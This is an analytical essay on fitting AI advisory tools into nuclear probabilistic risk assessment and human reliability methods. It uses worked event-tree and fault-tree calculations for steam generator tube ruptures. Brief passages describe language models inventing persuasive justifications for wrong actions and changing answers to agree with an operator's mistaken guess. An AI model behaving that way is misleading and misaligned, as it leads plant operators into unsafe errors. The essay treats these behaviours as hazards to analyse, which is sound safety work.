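INL's model of common cause failure estimates the probability that redundant copies of software fail together by multiplying the software's failure probability by a factor that is higher when the copies are less protected against shared failures. Analysts determine the factor by adding up scores for seven features, including testing and the similarity of the inputs. It ranges from 0.0008 with the strongest protection in every category to 0.76 with the weakest. Shorthill and colleagues cite 10⁻⁴ per demand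 as a common estimate for software failure. At that probability, two independent trains would both fail with a probability of 10⁻⁸, but with the weakest protection this rises to 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the second train removes only about a quarter of the risk of software failure.

Using different software on each train protects against shared failures less than one might expect. Shorthill and colleagues mention four mathematics programs that gave the same wrong results in 1990, although different companies had written them in different languages. Two neural networks with different designs could share a weakness if their developers trained both on the same simulator runs. INL groups components by shared inputs, functions and designs, but none of the seven scores covers training data. An analyst of learned software should add training data as another possible shared cause.

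### A worked example with a shared sensor

Imagine a learned controller that isolates the leaking steam generator after a tube rupture. If it fails, the crew can isolate the generator by hand. Both rely on the same radiation monitor. The fault tree has one AND gate above two OR gates:

- The generator is not isolated in time (AND)
  - The controller fails (OR)
    - The monitor misleads: S = 0.002
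    - The controller fails for its own reasons: A = 0.02
  - The crew fails (OR)
    - The monitor misleads: S = 0.002
    - The crew errs for its own reasons: H = 0.011

The probabilities are illustrative, except for H, which is SPAR-H's standard value. S appears twice but is a single event, so it must have the same name in both places. The software can then reduce the tree to two minimal cut sets: S alone, or A and H together. The probability of failure is 0.002 + (0.02 × 0.011), or about 2.2 × 10⁻³.

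If the analyst mistakenly gave the monitor a separate event on each side, the result would be about 0.022 × 0.013, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost eight times too low.

The shared sensor also limits how much a better controller can lower the total. Reducing A tenfold lowers the total by only 9%, and a second copy of the controller on the same monitor would do no better. If the crew also had an independent instrument and used it to recover from nine in ten misleading readings, the total would fall to about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, a fivefold improvement. The tree is pessimistic because it models the crew as always failing when the monitor is bad, whereas the Palo Verde crew did eventually isolate the leaking generator.

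A tool might also detect faulty input. Shorthill and colleagues tested a filter that compares each input and prediction with nearby training data and rejects predictions with too little support. The model in their test estimated fuel temperature in a simulated experimental reactor from the coolant's flow and temperature. During a simulated loss of flow, they made the temperature sensor drift by 0.1 °C per second. Of about 2,000 predictions, 1,310 were wrong by more than 10 °C, and the filter rejected them all. It also rejected 376 of the 691 acceptable predictions.

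In the fault tree, such a filter replaces a wrong output with no output. The crew would still be reading the same bad monitor, so S would remain a cut set unless the rejection led them to question the reading. A drifting sensor could also produce readings that match a different plant state in the training data, and the filter might then accept the wrong prediction.

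## Building an event tree for an operator who receives AI advice

The fault tree for an AI advisory system gives the probability that its advice is wrong. To convert this into a human error probability, the analyst needs an event tree that includes the operator's response. Operators can reject wrong advice, and correct advice does not change the outcome if they had already reached the same answer. The example is again a tool that identifies the leaking steam generator after a tube rupture.

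### Four branches

The simplest tree has two headings: whether the advice is right, and whether the operator follows it. *PSA Integration*, a page of the online *Nuclear AI Wiki*, lists the four resulting paths:

1. The advice is right and the operator follows it: success.
2. The advice is right and the operator overrides it: possible error, from too little trust.
3. The advice is wrong and the operator follows it: possible error, from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently.
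4. The advice is wrong and the operator overrides it: success.

The wiki condenses six reports by Hildebrandt (2026), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, where Bye also works. According to *Report 5*, the wiki's summary of Hildebrandt's work on HRA, all the probabilities are illustrative because nobody had data from nuclear evaluations of AI as of April 2026. Researchers had already tested older advisory systems on operators, including DISKET at Halden, so this may be true only of language models.

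If f is the chance that the advice is right, the tree gives

P(failure) = f × P(operator overrides right advice) + (1 − f) × P(operator follows wrong advice).

Suppose f is 0.99, and the operator overrides correct advice 1% of the time and follows wrong advice half the time. The failure probability is then 0.0099 + 0.005, or about 0.015.

An analyst cannot tell from this figure whether the tool helps, because the tree leaves out how well the operator would have done alone. Path 4 also counts every rejection of wrong advice as a success, but an operator who rightly doubts that generator B is leaking may still choose C when the broken tube is in A. This problem does not arise in experiments with only two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, people judged German market listings with AI advice, and the experimenters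 scored the same four outcomes.

Another wiki page, *Human Reliability Analysis*, treats paths 2 and 3 as new human failure events and adds a third, in which the operator fails to notice that a language model has made something up. But an invented fact is one form of wrong advice, so a PRA that included all three as separate events would count some failures twice.

### An operator who judges first

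Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, included the operator's own judgment. Working at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, they modeled an operator who diagnoses the fault alone and then compares the result with that of a fault diagnosis system. Four probabilities describe the outcome:

- b: the unaided operator misjudges.
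- f: the advice is right.
- q: an operator who was right resists wrong advice.
- r: an operator who was wrong changes to the right answer after seeing right advice.

The table works through the branches with b = 0.01 (SPAR-H's standard value for diagnosis), f = 0.99, and q and r both 0.5.

| Operator's own judgment | Advice | Operator's response | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps the answer | Success | (1 − b)f = 0.9801 |
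| Right | Wrong | Resists | Success | (1 − b)(1 − f)q = 0.00495 |
| Right | Wrong | Gives in | Failure | (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − q) = 0.00495 |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the right answer | Success | b·f·r = 0.00495 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer | Failure | b·f(1 − r) = 0.00495 |
| Wrong | Wrong | None that helps | Failure | b(1 − f) = 0.0001 |

The last two failures add up to b − b·f·r, so the total is

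failure = b + (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − q) − b·f·r.

The middle term represents the errors the tool introduces, and the last term represents those it removes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, derived the same formula for people making judgments with two possible answers in medicine and other fields. They used it to predict whether AI advice or an alternative arrangement would produce more accurate decisions, and were right in 37 of 41 comparisons.

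In the table, the failure probability is 0.01, the same as without the tool, but about half of the failures are new. In these, an operator who had correctly identified the leaking generator gives in to the tool's wrong advice and isolates a sound one. Unaided operators may fail in other ways, such as by taking too long to decide. If the two kinds of failure have different consequences for the plant, the PRA needs separate branches for them.

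### How good the advice has to be

The tool helps if it removes more errors than it introduces. In terms of odds, the condition is

f / (1 − f) > (1 − b) / b × (1 − q) / r.

If q and r are both 0.5, the last fraction equals 1 and the condition reduces to f > 1 − b, which means the tool must be right more often than the unaided operator. With b = 0.01, the failure probability is 0.0055 at f = 0.999, 0.010 at f = 0.99 and 0.030 at f = 0.95. The last value is three times the unaided operator's failure probability.

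The same rule holds whenever q and r add to 1. In that case the operator switches to the tool's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, and so cannot tell good advice from bad. When both are 0.5, the operator switches at random in half of all disagreements, and the failure probability is the average of the operator's and the tool's.

Equal values of q and r do not ensure that the tool helps. Lee and colleagues set both at 0.3 for novices, who would then accept 70% of wrong advice but only 30% of the right advice that contradicts them. That is worse than deciding by coin toss, and the tool would need an f above 0.9957 to help. People who judge advice better can benefit from a less accurate tool. In Berger and colleagues' non-nuclear data, people resisted wrong advice 80% of the time and adopted right contrary advice 34% of the time. Those rates would lower the threshold for f to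 0.983.

The failure probability cannot fall below b(1 − r), which is 0.005 in the worked example, however accurate the tool is. Making a 99.9% reliable tool perfect would lower the failure probability by only 0.0005. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8, perhaps by showing the evidence behind the advice, would lower it by 0.003.

*PSA Integration* lists AI reliability and automation bias as the two main sources of uncertainty. Automation bias matters less when the AI is more reliable. Reducing q from 0.5 to 0.3 adds about 0.01 to the failure probability when f is 0.95, but only 0.0002 when f is 0.999.

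Nobody has good values for q or r, so *PSA Integration* recommends assuming pessimistic ones and checking whether the tool still helps. The analyst has to choose the two values together. An operator with strong automation bias has a low q but a high r, because someone who follows the tool too readily also accepts its corrections. At the extreme (q = 0, r = 1), the operator always follows the tool and fails exactly as often as it does. Setting both q and r low describes an operator who tends to believe the tool only when it is wrong, and could lead the analyst to reject a useful tool.

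Bye suggests the "wild idea" of giving operators good and bad advice at random to keep them alert. This would lower f in the hope of raising q. If one message in twenty from a 99.9% reliable tool were deliberately wrong, operators would have to resist about 99.5% of wrong advice to keep the failure probability at 0.0055, assuming r stayed at 0.5. The idea looks more promising for training exercises, where bad advice cannot harm the plant.

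### What Lee, Kim and Seong calculated

Lee and colleagues built their tree into a Bayesian belief network, a model of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. The network has four plant states (normal operation, loss of coolant, tube rupture and steam line break) and 15 indicators. The modeled operator begins 99.97% sure that the plant is operating normally and revises that belief by Bayes' rule as the indicator readings change.

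In the scenario, a steam generator tube ruptures at a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor of a type used in South Korea, and a common cause has disabled the sensors that measure pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls reactor pressure. A simulator run showed that the plant would neither shut down nor start emergency injection automatically. The first evaluation covers shutting down, or tripping, the reactor by hand, and the second covers isolating the leaking steam generator.

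The probabilities of misreading an instrument, skipping a step or choosing the wrong switch come from a 1983 handbook written for the NRC. Lee and colleagues had no data on the advisory systems, so they assumed reliabilities of 95%, 99% and 99.9%. They also assumed that skilled operators would detect a wrong diagnosis half the time and, when the diagnosis was right, would correct their own mistakes half the time. For novices they assumed 30% in both cases. When one of the aids, an operation validation system, warned operators about an inappropriate action, Lee and colleagues assumed that 70% of skilled operators and 50% of novices would recognize their error.

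The results for a skilled operator trying to trip the reactor were as follows.

| Case | Equipment | Failure at 99.9% reliability | At 99% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analog indicators only | 0.0174 | 0.0174 | 0.0174 |
| 2 | Digital indicators only | 0.0145 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 3 | Analog indicators, fault diagnosis | 0.0140 | 0.0166 | 0.0292 |
| 4 | Digital indicators, fault diagnosis | 0.0120 | 0.0142 | 0.0263 |
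| 5 | Analog indicators, computerized procedures | 0.0139 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| 6 | Digital indicators, fault diagnosis, computerized procedures | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |
| 7 | Case 6 plus operation validation | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |

Cases 6 and 7 match because the model leaves out wrong actions in this task, so the validation system has nothing to catch.

With all the aids at 99.9% reliability, the failure probability falls by 71%, from 0.0174 to 0.0050. At 95% reliability, it rises to 0.0195. Isolating the generator is harder. The skilled operator's failure probability is 0.0228 without aids and 0.0067 with the best ones. Aids at 95% still help slightly, lowering it to 0.0212. Novices do worse at both tasks with the 95% aids than with none.

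These figures do not follow from the formula, because the network also models misread instruments and skipped steps. In Case 1 the network gives the tube rupture a probability of 0.9925, which corresponds to a b of about 0.0075. With that b, the formula predicts that a fault diagnosis system with 99% reliability would make a skilled operator slightly worse, but in the network it makes the operator slightly better, as Case 3 shows.

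The study also does not show how much of the 71% reduction comes from the advice, since no case combines digital indicators and computerized procedures without fault diagnosis. At 95% reliability, digital indicators alone or computerized procedures alone would help the operator more than the full set, probably because of the unreliable diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the aids work better together, because digital indicators, fault diagnosis and computerized procedures have a combined gain of 0.0125, while their separate gains add up to 0.0100. The extra gain comes entirely from the computerized procedures, which reduce the failure probability by 0.0035 on their own but by 0.0070 when added to the other two aids. The handbook's values for skipping a step with and without the checklist that these procedures provide also differ by 0.007, so the smaller, stand-alone gain is the surprising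 one, and the case for a benefit from combining the aids looks weak. Lee and colleagues also conclude that novices benefit more, which is true in absolute terms, but the proportional reductions in trip failures are almost equal (70% and 71%).

The model has a single operator instead of a crew. Lee and colleagues describe it as a feasibility study and call for experiments. In May 2007, Lee and Seong had reported a small experiment in *Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems*, with 17 graduate students on a simplified simulator. Over eight events, the students averaged 0.88 wrong diagnoses without aids, 0.65 with the fault diagnosis system, and 0.47 with that system and an improved alarm display. This supports the idea that such aids help, but Lee and Seong did not separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong, so their results cannot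 provide values for f, q or r.

### When the advice comes first

The 2008 tree describes an operator who reaches a diagnosis before seeing the tool's diagnosis. If the tool displays its answer as soon as an alarm sounds, the operator may never form a separate judgment. The analyst would then have to return to the four-way tree and estimate two HEPs directly, one for operators who see correct advice and one for those who see incorrect advice.

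Wrong advice seen first can greatly reduce a person's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. These are relative drops of about 45% and 75%, close to the 50% and 70% that Lee and colleagues had assumed for skilled and novice operators. The match may be partly luck, because the experimenters had built up trust with ten correct suggestions and reading mammograms is very different from diagnosing a reactor accident.

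Making people answer before they see the AI's advice does not necessarily reduce errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases. In one condition its answer appeared with the photographs, and in another it appeared only if the person's own answer disagreed with it. The error rates were about 7.7% and 6.8% respectively, and did not differ significantly. People who answered first did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. If they had made the same mistake as the AI, its answer did not appear, so nothing prompted them to look again.

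In another of the experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so in 27% of cases, and followed the advice more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. An event tree for such a tool would need a heading for whether the operator asks, with separate values of b, q and r for when they do.

Having a tool can also change b. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that even highly accurate systems lead experts to verify less and consider fewer explanations. If b rose from 0.01 to 0.02 in the worked example, the failure probability with a 99.9% reliable tool would be 0.0105, slightly higher than before the plant installed it. If the tool then gave no output during an accident, the operator would fail with a probability of 0.02. For the "no output" branch, the analyst should therefore use an HEP for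 operators accustomed to having the tool.

### Errors that the operator and the AI share

The formula uses the same f whether the operator is right or wrong. In practice, the tool may fail more often on the faults that also confuse operators. The analyst can allow for this by using two values of f, one for each case:

failure = b + (1 − b)(1 − f when the operator is right)(1 − q) − b × (f when the operator is wrong) × r.

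Suppose the advice is right 99.9% of the time when the operator is right, but only half the time when the operator is wrong. With q and r at 0.5, the failure probability is 0.0080 instead of 0.0055. The tool's overall accuracy would be 99.4%, but a developer who tested it mainly on faults that operators diagnose easily would measure close to 99.9%.

Shared errors matter most when operators judge advice well. If q and r were both 0.9, a tool with 99.4% accuracy would reduce the failure probability to 0.0016 with independent errors, but only to 0.0056 with the shared errors above.

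In Kokje and colleagues' study, before seeing any advice, people were wrong in 25.6% of the cases the AI got wrong, but in only 10.6% of those it got right. When people erred, the AI was right about 84% of the time, compared with 92.5% overall. Assuming independent errors and using the study's rates of accepting advice, an analyst would have predicted a final error rate of 6.4%, slightly below the actual 6.8%. The effect could be much larger in a control room, where errors are rarer and a single shared cause could account for most of them.

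Faulty sensors are one such cause. In Lee and colleagues' scenario, a common cause has disabled several sensors, yet the diagnosis system's reliability stays fixed.

If the analyst can identify the shared cause, it is better to give it its own heading and work through the tree separately for each of its states. Suppose the radiation monitor gives a misleading reading in 0.2% of accidents, and that b is 0.5 and f is 0.1 in those accidents. With q and r still at 0.5, the failure probability is 0.70 in those accidents and 0.0055 in the rest. The overall probability is about 0.0069, and a fifth of it comes from the 0.2% of accidents with a misleading reading.

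Shared errors can also slow a crew's recovery. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's answer as independent evidence even though it overlaps with their own. If the AI's answer and the person's own evidence are equally precise, and the person has no other information, the advice halves the expected squared error when there is no overlap. When the overlap is complete, the advice doesn't reduce the error, but the person becomes just as confident.

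A crew that agrees with the tool on the wrong generator may therefore be slow to reconsider, so the analyst should raise the failure probabilities of later recovery actions on that branch. HRA already has a procedure for linked human errors in the NRC guidance for the IDHEAS-ECA method. Analysts work out how one human failure changes the context of the next, then recalculate the probability of the later failure. *PSA Integration* places the dependence between human and AI somewhere between zero and complete, and calls for new methods to model it.

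### A list of candidates instead of one answer

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe a display for a commercial plant that lets the operator open a list of possible faults with a confidence level for each, along with the reasons and a check for faulty signals. The display does not give a single confirmed diagnosis. Such advice can be partly right, so the tree needs three branches: the true fault is at the top of the list, lower down, or missing.

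Suppose the true fault is at the top of the list 95% of the time, lower down 4% of the time and missing 1% of the time. An operator with the correct diagnosis might abandon it 50% of the time if it is missing from the list, but only 10% of the time if it appears lower down, because the list gives it some support. An operator with the wrong diagnosis might find the true fault 50% of the time if it is at the top and 30% of the time if it is lower down. With b = 0.01, the failure probability is about 0.014. That is less than half the 0.030 for a tool that gives one answer and is right 95% of the time, but still higher than with no tool. These response rates are invented, and Cho and Lee's paper covers only the design of the display, so researchers would have to measure how operators use such a list.

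### Keeping the judgments independent

Berger and colleagues propose that people judge cases without seeing the AI's answer. One person and the AI assess each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, which together contain more than 41,000 human decisions, this arrangement was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice.

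For two-way decisions with b = 0.01 and f = 0.95, adding a second operator would reduce the failure probability to 0.0011 if all errors were independent, compared with 0.030 when the AI acts as an adviser. But two operators with the same training and the same readings are unlikely to make independent errors. If the second repeated the first one's mistakes half the time, the failure probability would be about 0.0055, still lower than for one operator alone.

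The arrangement performs worse than advice when the AI is wrong. The second person then rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of disagreements, while people who had judged correctly before receiving wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues still found a net gain because the AI was right in 77% of cases. In an accident unlike anything in the training data, f could be much lower, which could turn the gain into a loss. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the same arrangement, finds it promising if the AI is about as accurate as the average person or better, and if its errors overlap with people's errors less than people's errors overlap with one another.

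A plant would also need a second qualified person who had not seen the AI's answer, and enough time to consult them. In the worked example, the operator and the AI would disagree about 6% of the time, and each disagreement would delay the crew while coolant continued to leak.

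## Fitting AI advice into established human reliability methods

An analyst can keep the HRA method the plant already uses and treat the AI tool as one more condition that affects the crew, instead of adding branches for right and wrong advice. This takes less work, and the resulting HEP is easier to compare with the others in the PRA. But the analyst has to decide which of the method's existing factors covers the tool, and that decision can change the HEP more than a large improvement in the tool would.

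### One tool and five SPAR-H results

Skogstad and colleagues suggest three SPAR-H factors that could account for AI. The interface factor already covers the adequacy of computer software. The complexity factor would apply when a tool makes a task easier or harder, and the training factor would cover whether operators know how to work with the tool.

Suppose a plant installs a tool that identifies the leaking steam generator after a tube rupture, and that the tool affects only the diagnosis. The HEP is then 0.01 times the diagnosis multiplier, plus 0.001 for the action. An analyst could make a case for any of these ratings:

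| Factor and rating | Analyst's reason | Diagnosis multiplier | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity: obvious diagnosis | The tool confirms what the instruments show | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Interface: good | The display makes the leaking generator easy to find | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| No change | The tool has no clear effect on performance | 1 | 0.011 |
| Complexity: moderate | The crew has to reconcile the tool's answer with the instruments | 2 | 0.021 |
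| Training: low | The crew has used the tool for only a month | 10 | 0.101 |

The highest HEP is fifty times the lowest, although the tool, the crew and the accident are the same.

The NRC's 2011 step-by-step guidance for SPAR-H narrows the choice somewhat. An analyst may call a diagnosis obvious only if there is a single event, the indications are clear, and the operators have met the situation before, at least in training. A tube rupture with working radiation monitors might qualify, but the Palo Verde rupture, with its defective monitor, would not. The largest credit is therefore available mainly for events that crews can diagnose with little help from the tool.

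The low training rating is also debatable. The guidance sets the threshold at about six months of relevant experience, but good training can make up for limited experience, and a crew may have practiced tube ruptures for years before the tool arrived. Analysts must also avoid counting one influence under two factors. An analyst who credited the same clear display as both a good interface and an obvious diagnosis would get an HEP of 0.0015.

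The SPAR-H multipliers are only partly empirical. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the developers drew on THERP, the 1983 handbook of human error rates, and other sources, and extrapolated by expert judgment where those sources had no suitable value. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* page contrasts the decades of evidence behind the standard factors with the lack of any for AI factors. This difference is real but smaller than the page implies, because some of the standard multipliers rest on expert judgment.

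### Why one AI multiplier is not enough

All five results in the table leave out how often the tool is wrong. SPAR-H has a rating for that situation, since failed and faulty indications count as a "missing/misleading" interface, with a multiplier of 50. If the analyst treats wrong advice in the same way, the HEP when the tool is wrong is 0.501. For a tool with a good interface that is right 99% of the time, the overall HEP is

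0.99 × 0.006 + 0.01 × 0.501 = 0.011,

the same as without the tool. If the tool is right 99.9% of the time, the HEP is 0.0065.

These results almost match those of the advice event tree with q and r both at 0.5, once the 0.001 for the action is added. The multipliers have the same effect as those two values, in that right advice removes half of the diagnosis errors and wrong advice leads the operator to fail half the time. The match is a coincidence, so it does not support either set of numbers.

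An analyst could also argue that wrong advice makes the interface only "poor", with a multiplier of 10, as long as the ordinary instruments work and the crew can see them. The HEP with wrong advice would then be 0.101 and the overall HEP 0.007, so the analyst could give the 99% tool a worthwhile credit. Whether the analysis shows any benefit from the tool therefore depends on this one rating.

The analyst applies SPAR-H unchanged, once for correct AI advice and once for wrong advice, much as Park and colleagues propose for working and failed displays. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H* page suggests adding multipliers instead, one for the AI's reliability and one for how well the operator's trust matches that reliability.

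A multiplier changes the failure probability in proportion to its unaided value. This is reasonable for the errors a tool removes, because it can correct more mistakes where operators make more. But the number of errors the tool introduces depends mainly on how often its advice is wrong and how often operators accept that wrong advice. For example, with q and r again at 0.5, a tool that is right 99% of the time lowers the failure probability on a hard diagnosis from 10% to 5.5%, a multiplier of 0.55. At an unaided rate of 1%, the tool makes no difference. At 0.1%, it raises the failure probability to 0.55%, a multiplier of 5.5. An analyst who applied the multiplier from hard diagnoses to easy ones like these would credit the tool with reducing errors when it actually increases them.

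### Petro-HRA: software or colleague

Petro-HRA, which Bye and others developed for the petroleum industry, also has factors for the interface, complexity and training, and Skogstad and colleagues think these could account for AI in the same way. They suggest that analysts might also use its teamwork factor if they came to regard an AI system more as a person than as software, though in 2024 this seemed to them like science fiction. In 2026, the Nuclear AI Wiki proposed modeling an advisory system as a member of the team.

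The choice affects what the analyst looks for. Under the interface factor, the analyst mainly checks whether operators can find and read the information they need. Under teamwork, the analyst looks at how the crew and the tool exchange information and settle disagreements, which is closer to what goes wrong when the advice is bad. But a human colleague can notice that a crewmate looks confused, or walk over to another panel to check a reading. An analyst who gives a tool full credit for good teamwork assumes it has abilities like these, which it may not.

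### IDHEAS-ECA: five ways for a task to fail

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method divides a human action into critical tasks, each of which can fail in five ways: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution, and coordination between teams. Twenty performance-influencing factors, the method's name for PSFs, describe the context. The analyst combines the chance of a cognitive failure, Pc, with the chance of running out of time, Pt:

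HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

The separate term for time is useful because a tool might speed up a diagnosis without making it more accurate. In Jung and colleagues' simulator records, isolation times had a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of three. If the times are normally distributed, about 4.8% of crews would miss a 25-minute limit. A tool that saved three minutes would reduce this to 0.4%. With Pc at 0.011, the HEP would fall from 0.058 to 0.015. But when the tool disagreed with the instruments and crews spent an extra five minutes working out why, half of them would miss the limit.

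The Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* page assigns four AI-related problems to the method's functions. Automation bias goes under decisionmaking. Alert fatigue, in which operators stop noticing a tool that has produced many unimportant messages, goes under detection. Mode confusion, a mistaken idea of what the tool is doing or how confident it is, goes under understanding. Failure to resolve a disagreement with the tool goes under teamwork, and this is the page's main reason for calling IDHEAS-ECA the most natural method to extend to AI.

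That reason is weak, because the fifth function covers coordination between separate teams, not conversation within a control room crew. The fifth function might apply if a technical support center used the tool and phoned its advice to the plant. Individuals or the crew as a whole perform the other four functions, and teamwork is one of the twenty factors. An operator who accepts the wrong leaking generator has also misunderstood the state of the plant, so in this example automation bias belongs under understanding at least as much as under decisionmaking.

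IDHEAS-ECA may suit AI better than SPAR-H because its factors are more specific. One covers whether information is available and reliable. Another, "system and I&C transparency", covers errors people make in unusual situations because they do not understand how a system works. An analyst could use the first for wrong advice and the second for an opaque tool, without inventing a new category. However, the values for these factors do not come from studies of AI advice. The NRC has also funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how the method combines the effects of its factors.

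### ATHEANA: when the wrong action looks right

ATHEANA, another NRC method, focuses more on finding dangerous situations than on quantifying them. Its central idea is the error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes an unsafe action seem reasonable. This makes it well suited to analyzing errors of commission.

Suppose generator A is leaking, but its radiation monitor has failed low, while the monitor on generator B reads high because of old contamination. The tool identifies B as the leaking generator. An operator who checks this advice against the monitors finds that they support it, and isolates B, which is intact. Each step is sensible, and a more careful operator using the same monitors would do the same.

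The Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA* page points to two further hazards with language models. They can invent a fluent justification for a wrong action, and they can agree with an operator's mistaken first guess. The second especially complicates an analyst's work, because the tool would then be wrong most often when the operator was also wrong.

Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyze how people fail in them, and SPAR-H to calculate the HEP. Starting with ATHEANA makes sense because the other methods can quantify only scenarios someone has already thought of. Ending with SPAR-H is harder to justify, since IDHEAS-ECA already gives an HEP and recalculating it in SPAR-H would compress a detailed analysis into eight broad factors.

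### Whether the methods need rebuilding

Skogstad and colleagues describe three difficulties for conventional HRA. One is quantification, which they consider perhaps the easiest, and the lack of a suitable factor is only part of it. Another is that analysts are unlikely to understand fully how a model with millions or billions of parameters will behave. The third is that freezing the model to keep the analysis valid would remove some of its capabilities.

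Skogstad and colleagues are more concerned about changes in the operators' work. Conventional human reliability analysis can handle a person who supervises automation, but it becomes unreliable when that person hardly ever has to act. As trust grows, operators may check less and react more slowly, until they are only nominally involved in decisions. Because this happens gradually, analysts have no clear point at which to change a rating, and Skogstad and colleagues expect them to be too optimistic.

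The remaining difficulty is indirect effects, such as new training needs and changes in staffing or professional status. Skogstad and colleagues cite research on shipping in which new technology eroded traditional seamanship and created safety problems. SPAR-H can represent some of these effects. Under the NRC guidance, an analyst may rate training as low if operators do not regularly rehearse important skills, which would raise the diagnosis part of the HEP tenfold. But SPAR-H applies this increase in a single step even though skills fade over years, and an operator with long service could easily keep the normal rating.

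Bye is more confident in the existing methods. Digital systems and automation may have created new ways for people to fail, but Bye doubts that AI adds others, because the person's role matters more than how engineers built the technology. Most modern HRA methods start from the person, so analysts can still use them. The trials of the 1980s and 1990s lend this some support, because an operator deciding whether to believe a rule-based diagnosis had much the same task as one judging a neural network's diagnosis today.

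The argument applies less well to language models, because how they are built affects what the operator sees. Unlike a rule-based system, a language model can invent a persuasive reason for its answer or change its answer to suit the user. Both behaviors could make bad advice harder to reject without changing the operator's formal role. Bye also asks whether people who have long done nothing but monitor a plant will still be able to intervene, a concern similar to that of Skogstad and colleagues.

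Hildebrandt's *Nuclear AI Wiki* takes the opposite position, arguing in *Human Reliability Analysis* that all three methods it examines (SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA) need structural extension. Its most specific argument is about dependence, or how strongly one human failure affects the next, which SPAR-H rates on five levels from zero to complete. It argues that with an AI adviser, the next error depends on whether the earlier action was right, whether the advice was right, and how the operator responded to it.

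However, an event tree can track these conditions, and the analyst can choose a dependence level for each branch. Suppose a crew has isolated the wrong generator and later has a chance to recover. The HEP for the recovery would be 0.011 if the two tasks were independent. If the tool's advice still supports the mistake, the analyst might choose high dependence, for which SPAR-H's formula gives (1 + 0.011)/2, or about 0.51. If the advice now contradicts the crew, low dependence might be reasonable, and the HEP would be (1 + 19 × 0.011)/20, or about 0.06. This approach uses the existing formulas unchanged, but nobody has tested these choices of dependence level for AI advice.

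Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the HRA method ends and the PRA begins. The wiki is right that SPAR-H cannot represent both right and wrong advice in one calculation, but it can supply an error probability for each branch of a larger model. Skogstad and colleagues would ideally create new task types and factors for AI, and suggest that analysts consider dynamic methods, which simulate the crew over time.

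### Who notices that the automation has failed

*Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) proposes adding properties of the automation to the existing sets of factors. It draws on research into ships and road vehicles, where people already supervise systems that drive or steer.

One property of AI advice is its level of automation. On a ten-level scale from 1978, a computer at level 4 suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the action if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. If a distracted operator doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but carries out the action at level 6, even if the action is wrong. The level may also change during an accident, as in the adaptive computerized procedures that Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) discuss. A single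 rating for the whole event would then miss the change.

Another factor is transparency, meaning how much the system shows of what it is doing and why. Cheng and colleagues cite a Halden experiment in which transparency improved performance when it concerned the automation of individual components, but not when it concerned an agent controlling the wider system. Reviews in other fields generally find that transparency improves situation awareness, but it can also lead to too much trust, and the reviews disagree on whether it adds to mental workload. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a more transparent tool always warrants a lower HEP.

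The most useful addition to a PRA is probably the distinction between passive and proactive takeovers. In a passive takeover, the automation detects that it cannot handle the situation and alerts the operator. In a proactive takeover, the automation does not detect its own failure, so the operator has to notice the problem without an alert. A PRA might record both failures as "operator fails to take control," but the proactive case requires an extra detection step.

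Suppose operators fail to take over 1% of the time after an alert and 20% of the time without one, and the automation misses 10% of its own failures. The overall HEP is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.029, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the cases without an alert. Halving the operators' error rate after an alert would lower the total to 0.0245, while halving the share of failures that the automation misses would lower it to 0.0195.

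Cheng and colleagues report that in studies of vehicles and ships, people more often failed to take over at higher levels of automation, for both kinds of takeover. This may be because they lose track of the situation or trust the automation too much. Existing HRA methods cover trust within teams and organizations but include little on trust in automation. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to plants, because a driver may have seconds to respond, while a control room crew often has minutes, separate alarms and an automatic shutdown system.

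The proposal does not yet include any multipliers. Cheng and colleagues do not specify how to measure trust and awareness in a control room, or how much either changes the probability of a failed takeover. If the level of automation affects trust, and trust affects takeover, separate multipliers for all three would count the same effect more than once.

### Tests that could decide between the views

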